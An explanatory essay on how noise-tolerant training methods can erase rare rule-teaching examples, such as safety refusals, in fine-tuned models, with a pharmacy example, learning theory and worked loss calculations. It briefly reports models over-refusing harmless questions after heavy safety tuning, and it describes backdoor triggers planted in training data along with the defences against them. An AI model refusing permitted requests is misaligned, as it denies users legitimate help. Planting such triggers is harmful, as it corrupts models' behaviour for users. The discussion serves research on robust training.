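# How noise-tolerant learning can override rules given as training examples

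## Why a rare rule and a labelling mistake can look the same to a learner

Noise-tolerant learning is machine learning from data that contains wrong answers. Its methods aim to keep the result nearly the same when a limited share of the examples are mistaken, and most do this by giving less weight to examples that disagree with the rest. Usually the disagreement is an error, and discounting it does no harm. But developers also deliberately add examples that disagree with the rest to teach a rule, such as refusing a certain kind of question. These constraint examples are often few, and a method that discounts errors can discount the rule too.

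### Rules given as examples

A programmer would normally write a rule as code, such as "if the patient is under two, give no dose". A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has no obvious place for such a line. The code would also have to recognise the question and the child's age before it could apply the rule, but parents phrase the same question in many ways, and they may give the age three messages earlier or write "she turned one in March". So developers collect conversations that show the behaviour they want. Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* makes the general point that for many real problems it is "significantly easier to collect the data" than to write the program.

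Developers usually use such conversations for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on example inputs with target answers. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals of harmful requests, to 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred were enough to make the models substantially safer, but with larger amounts the models began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that merely resembled harmful ones. This is one reason constraint examples stay rare. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used roughly similar proportions, with 1,800 general instructions and 200 hand-picked harmful queries.

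OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a known weakness of teaching by example. Earlier safety training used written policies only to produce the labels, so the model never saw the policy text and had to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples". OpenAI's remedy was to train on the policy text as well. Without that text, nothing in the data marks which examples are meant to teach a rule and which are just examples.

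### A pharmacy assistant

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on 10,000 dialogues to answer pharmacy customers' questions. Each dialogue pairs a question with the reply the model should learn to give.

| Dialogues | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose for a patient aged two or over | 9,880 | 98.8% |
| Refusal to give a dose for a child under two, with referral to a pharmacist | 20 | 0.2% |
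| Plain annotation errors | 100 | 1.0% |

The errors are ordinary ones in which an annotator attached the reply meant for another question, confused two drugs, or misplaced a decimal point. No correct dialogue gives a dose for a child under two, so the rule has no exceptions in the data. The numbers are invented, but five mistakes for every statement of the rule is a plausible ratio.

Training makes repeated small corrections to a model. For each question, the model assigns probabilities to the possible replies, and a formula called the loss turns the probability of the target reply into a penalty. This is usually the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. A target with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and a target with probability 0.02 has a loss of about 3.9. The training program then computes the gradient, a list of slopes showing how the loss would change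 if each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters) moved a little. It shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of dialogues. A language model actually produces a reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the loss of a reply is the sum of its tokens' losses, but for now we can treat each reply as a single choice.

*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) points out that the log loss has a large gradient when the model gives the target a low probability. Such an example therefore changes the parameters a lot. While the model still expects a dose, each of the 20 refusals counts for more than one ten-thousandth of the training signal, which helps the model learn the rule, but the 100 errors get the same extra weight.

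### Why developers want to tolerate errors

Label noise, meaning wrong answers attached to training inputs by mistake, carelessness or tampering, is common. Pellegrino and colleagues estimate that it usually affects 5% or more of the labels in well-established benchmark datasets. Estimates are higher for large image collections taken from the web. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) lists rates of about 8% for a set of animal photographs, 18.4% for a set of food photographs and 38.5% for a million clothing pictures whose labels came from the text around them on shopping sites.

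Large networks can learn such errors because they have enough capacity to fit even labels assigned at random. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen in medicine. If someone has labelled a harmless mole as melanoma, a network may use the lighting or sensor noise in that one picture to reproduce the label. Similarly, a pharmacy model could memorise a misplaced decimal point.

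The damage depends on how many labels are wrong. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared wrong labels with typing and grammar errors in the input, on three language models and three tasks. With 40% of the labels flipped, the small model Qwen2 fell from 94.4% to 57.7% accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews, while typing errors at the same 40% setting left it at 94.2%. With 20% flipped, the older GPT-2 lost less than one percentage point. An error rate of 1%, as in the pharmacy, might therefore barely affect average accuracy. The developer would still have reason to care, because a single memorised tenfold dose can hurt someone.

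### Three families of methods

Robust losses limit the influence of examples to which the model assigns very low probability. One loss that Pellegrino and colleagues test sets the penalty to zero once the target's probability drops below a cutoff, so the example no longer changes the parameters. Other robust losses reduce its influence more gradually.

In small-loss selection, the training program ranks the examples in each batch by current loss and updates the model only on those with the lowest losses, on the assumption that their labels are correct. Loss truncation is the same operation, described as dropping the examples with the highest losses.

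To filter a dataset, a developer trains a preliminary model on all the data, scores each example by how that model handled it, deletes the suspicious ones, and trains the final model on the rest.

Other approaches estimate how often annotators swap one label for another and correct the loss, for example, but these three act directly on examples that stand out. Statisticians have long given less weight to data points far from the fitted curve, because such points are more likely to be outliers. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) builds on that tradition. It also explains that selection by loss assumes deep networks learn common patterns first and memorise odd labels later. A low loss early in training therefore suggests a correct label, provided most labels are correct. A high loss is weaker evidence of a wrong label, and the paper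 criticises earlier methods for relying on it, because the discarded examples "may be clean".

### The signs they share

In one of the 20 refusals, a parent asks about paracetamol for a child of 14 months, and the target reply declines to give a dose. Many other dialogues contain nearly the same question about a child of three or four, and in every correct one the reply gives a dose. A model partway through training will therefore predict a dose here too. If it gives the refusal a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9.

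Now suppose an annotator mistakenly pasted a reply about antihistamines under a question about ibuprofen. The model predicts a dose of ibuprofen and gives the pasted reply a probability of 0.02, so the loss is again 3.9. Both examples are rare, surprising and contrary to the data for similar cases, and the loss doesn't show which one is the mistake.

A filter that uses only the loss would do poorly at separating the refusals from the errors. Suppose the developer estimates the number of errors correctly and deletes the 100 dialogues with the highest loss. If the refusals and errors together fill the top 120 places in random order, the filter removes on average 17 of the 20 refusals and leaves 17 errors in. Raising the contamination rate (the largest share of the data that a method assumes may be wrong) deletes more of the refusals. At 2%, the filter deletes 200 dialogues, including all the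 errors and refusals.

Experiments on images suggest that the overlap can be this bad in practice. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built training sets from standard collections of small photographs so that 20% of the images were atypical, 20% had shuffled labels and 60% were typical. They then ranked the images by the probability the network gave to each image's label. Without further intervention, the atypical and mislabelled images landed in the same low range, and by the end of training the ranking did not separate them. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) report the same problem with several other popular measures of difficulty, such as how late in training the network learns an example for good. When they removed the examples that were hard by that measure, the classifier got worse.

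Researchers who build filters know about this problem, but not every method allows for it. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) starts from the premise that the loss of a correctly labelled image declines steadily during training, while that of a mislabelled one may stay high or fluctuate, and it sorts all images into two groups on that basis. It has no separate group for hard clean examples, which are correctly labelled but have a loss that stays high. Li and colleagues compare a hard clean example with a mislabelled one. Both are pictures of moles, but one is labelled as melanoma, and the curves of the network's uncertainty during training are "nearly indistinguishable".

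These images are unusual examples of their class, and none contains a rule. The refusals in the pharmacy data directly contradict neighbouring examples, which probably makes the refusals harder to recognise as correct than the images, though in another respect they are easier.

### What still sets the rule apart

The 20 refusals all give the same kind of answer, and in all of them the patient is under two, which a model can detect from the input. The 100 errors share no such pattern. Knowing that an annotator misplaced a decimal point in one dialogue does not help to predict the reply in the next.

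The refusals look like noise only if the learner doesn't distinguish questions about children under two from other dosing questions. Refusals make up 0.2% of the answers to all dosing questions, but nearly all of the answers to questions about children under two. A learner that has identified this group will predict a refusal, and a dose will be the unusual answer. But to identify the group, it first has to learn from examples whose loss is still high.

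Several of the same experiments use this difference. D'souza and colleagues gave the network extra variants, flipped and cropped, of the images it was least sure about. The atypical images became easier to learn but the mislabelled ones did not, and the two groups stayed separate for the rest of training. Maini and colleagues trained a network on half of the data until it had learned every label, then trained it on the other half and recorded when it forgot each example from the first. It forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. On a photograph collection with 10% wrong labels, forgetting time separated wrong labels from right ones with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Measures taken from the first round of training scored between 0.58 and 0.90. In the pharmacy example, each half would contain about ten refusals. The second ten would reinforce the rule,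 but nothing in the second half would reinforce any particular labelling mistake from the first. Li and colleagues use another cue, whether the network's own prediction eventually matches the given label, which tends to happen for hard images with correct labels but mostly does not for mislabelled ones.

All three techniques let the network train on the doubtful examples before anyone judges them. A robust loss or an early truncation step doesn't give the network that chance to learn the rule. Pellegrino and colleagues do start with one pass of ordinary log loss, because otherwise their cutoff would also exclude many correct examples, but one pass may not be enough to learn a rule that appears in 20 of 10,000 dialogues.

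Mistaken labels can also agree with each other. Li and Zhu describe kinds of label noise in which the errors follow a pattern, because annotators confuse one class with its nearest neighbour or mislabel inputs with certain features. If one annotator misread the guidelines and refused every question about ibuprofen, those refusals would agree with each other and share a readable condition, just as intended refusals do. They differ only in whether the developer wanted them, and the dialogues do not contain that information.

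### Low readings over Antarctica

In a well-known case from atmospheric science, an automatic check set aside a true signal because it was unexpected. In the popular version, NASA would have discovered the Antarctic ozone hole before British scientists reported it in May 1985 if its software had not thrown out the very low satellite readings as errors. *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, says the researchers told their computer to ignore everything outside the expected range.

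The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had heard the story told as a warning against robust statistics, and he asked NASA about it. His *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) printed the reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units (a measure of the total ozone overhead) as possible errors but deleted nothing. The threshold was sensible, since nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. In July 1984 the team noticed a sudden rise in flags in the data for the previous October. It checked the flagged readings against the ground station at the South Pole, which was reporting 300 units because of a measurement error. This falsely reassured the team and delayed it by months.

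Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, add the technical cause. The software calculated ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, covering 200 to 650 units, and could not reliably process readings far outside that range. They describe a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica, which is closer to the popular story than McPeters's letter was. However, the team still had the readings and could go back to them.

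An earlier sign had come from the location of the rejected readings. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls plotting in 1978 where the processing of older satellite data had failed. One type of failure was an implausibly low ozone value. The failures were mostly over the Antarctic. The senior scientists at the meeting debated the plot for most of an hour but did not resolve the matter.

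## What can be proved about keeping rare rules while tolerating errors

The failures on Kleespies's plot clustered over the Antarctic. The rejected readings were consistent with both a real loss of ozone and software that broke down in Antarctic conditions. Labelled examples can likewise be consistent with both a rare rule and a cluster of errors. A short proof shows how much this ambiguity limits a learner, but it holds only under certain assumptions about where errors occur.

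### Two worlds with the same data

For simplicity, suppose the pharmacy assistant can only reply "dose" or "refuse", and ignore the 100 ordinary errors. Let the region be the set of questions about children under two, and let r be the probability that a question falls in it (0.2% in the example). Every training example is labeled "refuse" if it is in the region and "dose" otherwise.

These examples have two possible explanations. Either a dose is the right answer to every question and a careless annotator mislabelled everything in the region, or the region has its own rule, refusal is the right answer there, and nobody made a mistake. A pharmacist knows which is true, but the learner can't tell from the examples alone.

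Because the examples are identical, training produces the same classifier in both worlds. (If the method uses random numbers, it produces each possible classifier with the same probability in both.) Now take any question in the region. If the classifier answers "dose", it is wrong in the second world, and if it answers "refuse", it is wrong in the first. Each question is therefore an error in exactly one world. If we measure errors on the region as a share of all questions, this gives:

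error in the first world + error in the second world = r

So the error is at least r/2 in at least one world. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the new examples would also be the same in both worlds. Allowing more kinds of reply doesn't help either, because a reply about the wrong drug is wrong in both worlds and only makes the sum of the two errors larger.

Half of r is only 0.1% here, but a classifier reaches that compromise only by refusing half of the questions about children under two and giving a dose for the other half. A method that reliably recovers the right answers in the first world has to answer "dose" to all of these questions. In the second world, the same method is wrong about every child under two, and its overall accuracy is still 99.8%.

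The contamination rate determines whether a method has to allow for the first world. A developer who sets it at 1% wants a method that tolerates any 100 wrong examples among 10,000, and those 100 could include all 20 refusals. At a rate of 0.1%, only ten examples could be wrong, so at least ten refusals would have to be correct, which rules out the first world. Even then, the method would need the assumption that every question in the region has the same right answer. Without it, the wrong refusals could be, for example, exactly those about children under one.

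### When corruption adds examples instead of changing them

Robust statistics often uses a slightly different assumption, the statistician Peter Huber's contamination model. A share 1 − c of the data comes from the true source, and the remaining share c can come from anywhere. The contamination adds wrong examples but does not remove right ones. If the right answer for small children were to give a dose, and customers asked about small children, the data would still contain some correct dialogues that give a dose.

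The two-world argument therefore needs a dataset with a conflict inside the region. Suppose it contains 20 refusals and 20 doses for children under two. Either the refusals are genuine and the doses are contamination, or the other way round. Both explanations require 0.2% contamination and produce the same data. In the clean data the region has probability c/(1 − c), or just over 0.2%, so a classifier's errors in the two worlds add up to that amount.

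The actual pharmacy data contain no such conflict. Under Huber's model, all 20 refusals could be contamination only if real customers practically never asked about children under two. Following the refusals would then cause almost no errors on real questions, so the model gives no reason to ignore them if the learner can distinguish questions about this age group from others.

The original argument needs a stronger adversary that can choose which examples to alter, which theorists call nasty noise. In the milder malicious noise, the examples are chosen at random, and the adversary can replace them with anything. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares the two and restates a well-known result that, under both, the share of corrupted examples is essentially a lower limit on the error rate that any learning algorithm can guarantee.

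The consequences for small groups are worse than that limit suggests. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) studies classifiers that make favourable or unfavourable decisions about members of a majority and a minority. The paper constructs two worlds that differ only in two rare kinds of case, where both the correct decisions and the group memberships are reversed. The adversary uses its share of the data to insert reversed copies of these cases until both worlds produce the same data. The learner must then choose between two classifiers, each of which suits only one world. Konstantinov and Lampert credit this technique to Michael Kearns and Ming Li.

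With malicious noise at a rate of 1%, their formulas give the following minimum losses compared with the best classifier.

| Minority's share of the population | Extra error overall | Extra gap between the groups in favourable decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 percentage point | 5.6 percentage points |
| 2% | 1 percentage point | 26 percentage points |
| 0.5% | 1 percentage point | 100 percentage points |

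In at least one of the two worlds, the learner suffers these losses with probability at least one half, however much data it has. The overall error barely changes from row to row, but the gap grows as the minority shrinks, roughly in inverse proportion to its size. In a second construction, the learner returns a classifier that is as accurate as possible overall. With a minority of 2%, that classifier still has an avoidable gap of 25 points, which a developer who monitored only accuracy would not detect.

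Konstantinov and Lampert also describe two fairly simple algorithms that, given enough data, come within a constant factor of these limits, so a more sophisticated algorithm could not do much better in the worst case. But the proof uses the population and adversary that hurt each learning method most, and real annotators rarely make the most damaging mistakes possible.

### Learners that see only averages

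A different line of theory restricts the learner instead of the errors. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) describes a model in which the learner receives estimates of probabilities instead of individual labelled examples. For example, it can request the probability that a random example concerns a child under two and has the label "refuse". Each estimate may be off by up to a stated tolerance. The model is intended to make the learner rely on the statistics of large samples and not on the "idiosyncrasies of a particular sample".

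Kearns proved that if a learner can efficiently learn a class of rules from such queries, it can also learn them from examples with randomly flipped labels, at any error rate below one half. The proof shows how to recover the clean probabilities from the noisy ones. Suppose 10% of all labels flip at random and the rule for small children is real. Without errors, the answer to the query above would be 0.2%. With errors, a tenth of the refusals turn into doses, so the noisy answer is 0.18%. In general, the noisy answer to this query is 0.8 times the clean answer plus 0.1 times the size of the region. The learner can measure the size of the region without using labels, so it can solve for the clean answer: (0.18% − 0.02%) / 0.8 = 0.2%.

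Random errors don't prevent the learner from finding the rule, but a coarse tolerance can. If two error-free worlds differ only in whether the rule holds, their labels differ only inside the region, so the true answers to any query differ by at most r. If the tolerance is at least r, the true answer from the world without the rule is also acceptable in the world with it. (A tolerance of r/2 is enough, because the midpoint is then acceptable in both.) The learner could then ask any number of queries and never find out that the rule exists. Kearns uses the same idea to show that learning to a low error requires fine tolerances. In that proof, everything the learner has to discover is in a small region, and the learner may get no information from a query whose tolerance matches the region's probability.

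More data allows a finer tolerance. The standard guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to one over the tolerance squared, so 10,000 examples support a tolerance of roughly 1%, five times the share of the refusals. But this guarantee overstates the data needed to detect rare events. The 20 refusals make up 0.2% of the examples, and a count of 20 typically varies by only four or five between samples, so a learner that counts them can easily tell 0.2% from zero. The rule is lost only if the method ignores every difference below some threshold above 0.2%.

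One of Kearns's examples shows how such a threshold replaces reasoning from counterexamples. An older algorithm by David Haussler learns rules of the form "yes if conditions A, B and C all hold". It starts with a list of every available condition and removes B as soon as it meets one "yes" example in which B does not hold, since B evidently isn't required. This is sound on clean data, but with noisy labels a single mistake can remove a condition that the rule needs. Kearns therefore has the learner estimate how often B fails among the "yes" examples, and keep B on the list if the estimate is small. This protects the list from errors, but it also means that genuine counterexamples have no effect if they fall below the threshold. Since the guarantee concerns average error, Kearns can set the threshold so that ignoring them adds little to that average.

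A learner can tolerate random errors and still use information that coarse averages lose. In *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries*, Jackson cites a result by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, who found a class of rules that an algorithm can learn efficiently from noisy examples but not from statistical queries, which provide only coarse averages.

### How much twenty examples can change under differential privacy

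Differential privacy directly limits the influence of each training example. Developers use it to prevent outsiders from learning whether a person's record was in the training data. A training method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε). An outcome can be any fact about the trained model, such as "it refuses to give a dose for a child of 14 months".

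The bound extends to groups of examples. Each added refusal multiplies the probability by at most exp(ε), so adding k refusals multiplies it by at most exp(kε).

Suppose that training without the refusals would have a 1% chance of producing a model that refuses in this case. With ε = 0.1, the 20 refusals can multiply this chance by at most exp(2), or about 7.4, so the probability of learning the rule is at most 7.4%, however clear and consistent the refusals are. Reaching 95% would take at least 46 refusals. With ε = 1, the factor for 20 examples is about 485 million, which is too large to limit anything, and five refusals could in principle be enough. Many practical methods use a looser definition that also allows a small additive change, δ, in the probability. If δ is 0.00001, this adds about 0.13 percentage points to the limit for 20 examples at ε = 0.1.

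This bound applies even if the data is unambiguous and everyone agrees that the refusals are correct. The limit that keeps 20 planted falsehoods from changing the model also keeps 20 deliberate refusals from changing it. A weak privacy setting removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the rule.

### When single examples have to count

Limiting the influence of single examples also reduces a learner's accuracy. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) calculated by how much. In Feldman's definition, a learner memorises an example's label if the trained classifier is much more likely to give that label when the example is in the training set than when it is not.

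Feldman models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, for example different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few are common, and a long tail are rare. Each has one correct label, which the learner often cannot infer from the other subpopulations. In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of about 1/n, so they will probably appear again. Others are far rarer and may never do so. A single example doesn't show which kind of subpopulation it came from, so a learner can't skip the examples that won't be useful later without also losing the ones that will.

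The theorem puts a number on this loss. For every example that is the only one of its subpopulation and whose label the classifier fails to reproduce, the expected error rises above the optimum by at least τ₁. This quantity is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once in the training data:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over the possible frequencies. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Each singleton not learned adds about 0.47/n to the expected loss. The rarest subpopulation has a frequency of only 0.09/n, so failing to learn an average singleton adds about five times as much loss as failing to learn one from the rarest subpopulation.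 Roughly 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, a learner that only guesses on them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

This result still holds when some labels are wrong, as long as each singleton's label is the one most likely to be correct. The loss from not memorising a singleton is proportional to how much more likely its label is than the next most likely one. Feldman makes an exception for mislabelled examples from subpopulations with many other examples, because the others reveal the correct label and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

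The pharmacy refusals fall under that exception only if the learner groups questions about children under two with other dosing questions. Feldman's theorem takes the subpopulations as given. In practice, Feldman notes, they depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data and may not match categories a person would recognise.

A cap on memorisation also hurts some groups more than others. In one of Feldman's calculations, two groups each contain 5,000 subpopulations, but one has 50,000 training examples and the other has 10,000. The cap stops any single example from raising the probability of its own label by more than 50 percentage points. This adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller one. With ten classes, a privacy guarantee of ε = ln 6 (about 1.8) has the same effect, because it lets an example raise the probability of its label from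 10% to at most 60%. Experiments on private training at about the same time found similar imbalances.

Later work extends the argument and questions how widely it applies. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a separate proof that accurate learners must memorise singletons, but considers it unclear how closely such settings resemble typical datasets. Another survey, *SoK* (2023), calls mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups "statistically indistinguishable" during training. That holds for an isolated example, but 20 examples that agree can be distinguishable from errors.

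### Scattered errors and concentrated errors

The two-world argument works only if the errors fall exactly where the rule applies. Suppose instead that every label has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the question and of all other labels. If a dose were the right answer for small children, about 18 of the 20 examples in the region would be labeled "dose". The probability that five labels in a row are all wrong is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, and for all 20 it is 0.1²⁰. Five refusals in a row would therefore be strong evidence for the rule, and 20 would leave practically no doubt.

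The labels don't have to be unanimous. At an error rate of 10%, a majority vote among five labels is wrong less than 1% of the time. At 40%, the chance that all five labels are wrong is already about 1%, so the learner needs more examples. At any error rate below one half, enough examples will reveal the correct label.

The region must be recognisable in advance, because among 10,000 labels with an error rate of 10%, about 1,000 are wrong, and a flexible enough learner can always find some odd description that covers exactly five of them. Even among ordinary groups, some may be entirely wrong by chance if the learner searches through many. Dividing the data into 2,000 groups of five gives an expected 0.02 groups in which every label is wrong, while dividing it into about 3,300 groups of three gives three or four. A learner that considers many possible exceptions therefore needs more agreeing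 examples before it accepts one.

The result holds even when errors come in bursts. Kearns considers an adversary that decides in advance when the labels will be unreliable, with an average error rate below one half. The adversary could make every label wrong for an hour. Because it chooses the times before knowing which questions will arrive, the errors still fall on a random selection of questions, and shuffling the examples makes the errors look almost like independent noise. Kearns warns that errors that depend on the question are much harder to handle, unless the learner can exploit some structure in them.

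In the pharmacy, a tired annotator who makes mistakes on all sorts of questions would do little damage to the rule. An annotator who misunderstands every question about small children could reverse it, even with fewer mistakes in total. The developer can reduce this risk by assigning each dialogue at random to one of ten annotators. A single annotator's misunderstanding then affects only about a tenth of the dialogues about small children, and most of their labels remain correct. But if the written guidelines are wrong, all ten annotators will probably make the same mistake.

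Tolerating 1% arbitrary corruption is therefore a very different guarantee from tolerating 1% independent label errors, although a developer could describe either as "robust to 1% noise". All 20 refusals could be wrong under arbitrary corruption, but this is practically impossible if the errors are independent. The proofs show what follows from each assumption, but not which assumption fits a particular dataset.

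### Planted patterns and natural ones

Security researchers face a similar problem with deliberate tampering. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to a small share of the training examples and gives them all the same label. For example, the attacker might put a small red square on some photographs and label them "dog". The trained model labels any picture with a red square "dog" but otherwise works normally. Many defences treat the altered examples as outliers and use robust statistics to remove them.

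Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no defence can work without assumptions about the data or the attack. The guarantees of robust statistics usually require clean data with a known distribution, such as a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs. They pasted realistic hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and kept the correct label "cat". The trained model then leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared on another kind of object, but a collection could easily contain cats in hats for innocent reasons. They also found a trigger in the unaltered collection. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make the model classify the whole picture as a tennis ball.

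Khaddaj and colleagues then identify the assumptions behind existing defences. Some assume that altered examples look different from clean ones inside the network, and others assume that the trigger is small. One assumes that training on the altered examples does not improve accuracy on the clean ones. Attackers can violate each of these assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues' own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. The method then deletes the examples that contain the strongest feature.

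The pharmacy refusals resemble a backdoor because they are a small group of examples that share a feature and are labeled differently from similar examples. Each additional refusal probably changes the model's answers about small children a great deal, so a filter that looks for the strongest feature might well select them. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test this case, but their definition of strength does not distinguish harmful features from intended ones.

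Another kind of defence provides a certificate, which is a proof that changing a fixed number of training examples cannot alter a given prediction. This defence works well only if every feature the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can change. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic because many useful features appear in only a few examples, and they cite Feldman's work on the long tail. In the pharmacy case, if a certificate guarantees that no 20 examples can change the model's reply about a child of 14 months, the 20 refusals cannot change it either. To make an exception for the refusals, the defence would need information from outside the data, such as a small trusted set of examples whose labels the developer has declared correct in advance.

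## What the update rules do to a rare example, worked through with numbers

A certificate limits how much a group of examples can change the finished model. Most noise-tolerant methods instead change how far each example moves the parameters during training. These changes follow formulas, so we can calculate their effect on one of the pharmacy refusals. Statisticians developed the main ideas for a simpler problem, estimating the centre of a set of measurements.

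### One extreme reading

Suppose 19 readings are spread symmetrically around 10, all within 1 of it, and a twentieth reading is 50. The mean of all 20 is 12. If the last reading were 500, the mean would be 34.5, and a single reading that is extreme enough can move the mean any distance.

An estimate of the centre is a point where the pulls of all the readings balance. For the mean, each reading pulls with a strength equal to its distance from the estimate. Peter Huber's estimate caps this pull. If the cap is 2, the reading of 50 pulls with a strength of 2 and the estimate settles at about 10.1. A reading of 5,000 would have the same effect.

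In the biweight, an estimate devised by the statistician John Tukey, a reading's pull first grows with its distance from the estimate, then shrinks, and is zero beyond a cut-off. With a cut-off of 5, a reading at distance d, up to 5, has a pull of d(1 − d²/25)². The reading of 50 has no pull, and the estimate is 10.

| Distance from the estimate | Pull on the mean | Pull on Huber's estimate | Pull on Tukey's biweight |
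|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 40 | 2 | 0 |

The two robust estimates differ more when several extreme readings agree. With five readings of 50 instead of one, Huber's estimate moves to 10.5, because each reading adds a pull of 2. The biweight estimate stays at 10, because each of those readings has zero pull. The biweight also has a second balance point at 50, where the readings near 10 have no pull. The program's starting point determines which of the two it finds. Similarly, a model partway through training starts from the predictions it has already learned from the majority.

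### The weight of a surprising answer

In classification, a lower probability for the target answer corresponds to a greater distance. The model computes a score z for the target, relative to all other answers, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and a score of −4.6 means 0.01. Each update raises z by an amount proportional to the example's weight, which is the absolute value of the slope of the loss with respect to z.

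Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a family of losses with an adjustable degree of tolerance:

loss = (1 − p^a) / a

As a approaches 0, this becomes the log loss. At a = 1 it is simply 1 − p, the linear loss. To find the weight, multiply two slopes. The loss falls with p at the rate p^(a−1), and p rises with z at the rate p(1 − p), so:

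weight = p^a (1 − p)

| Probability of the target | Log loss (a near 0) | a = 0.7 | Linear loss (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.09 |

If the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.01, that refusal therefore has a hundredth as much weight under the linear loss as under the log loss. Under the linear loss, it counts no more than an ordinary dialogue that the model already predicts with probability 0.99.

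Zhang and Sabuncu say the linear loss treats every sample equally, because its slope with respect to p is constant. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, measure the slope with respect to the score and conclude that the linear loss favours examples of moderate difficulty. For a refusal, the slope with respect to the score is more informative, because at very low probabilities even a sizeable change in the score barely changes p.

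The linear loss thus resembles Tukey's biweight, except that the weight never quite reaches zero. Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated version in which it does. This version has a cut-off like the one Pellegrino and colleagues test, set at a probability of 0.5. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) apply the same family of losses to each token when fine-tuning language models.

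### How long one example takes to learn

The weights determine how quickly the model learns an example. If no other example affects a given refusal, and its score rises continuously at a rate equal to its weight (gradient flow), the time needed to learn it is the integral of 1/weight over the scores it passes through. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time corresponds to about 100 updates on that refusal.

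Under the log loss, 1/weight is 1 + e^z. To get from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5, the score rises from −4.595 to 0, which gives:

time = 4.595 + (1 − 0.010) = 5.6

Under the linear loss, 1/weight is 2 + e^z + e^(−z), so:

time = 2 × 4.595 + (1 − 0.010) + (99 − 1) = 108.2

At a = 0.7, numerical integration gives 38.9 units. Nearly all the extra time under the linear loss comes from the term e^(−z), which is largest when the model gives the answer the least probability. Raising the probability from 1% to 2% takes 51 of the 108 units. If the refusal's probability starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the log loss needs 7.9 units and the linear loss about 1,013.

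A model trained with the linear loss would eventually learn the isolated refusal, but real training runs are finite. After 50 units, the log loss would have raised the refusal's probability to about 98%, and the linear loss to just under 2%.

This slowness occurs even when the labels are correct. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 categories, so an untrained network gives each correct label a probability of around 1%, similar to the refusal's. With clean labels, Zhang and Sabuncu reached 39.92% accuracy after seven passes through the data using the log loss, but no more than 38.29% in 2,000 passes using the linear loss. Ou and Zhang stretched the linear loss's weighting curve so that examples had a useful weight at the start, and accuracy rose from 3.7% to 71.0%.

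They also ran the opposite test, training a network on handwritten digits with wrong labels at a constant learning rate for much longer than usual. The network eventually memorised the wrong labels under the linear loss too, although such errors provably don't change the ideal solution for that loss. The loss's tolerance therefore depends partly on stopping training before the network learns the surprising examples.

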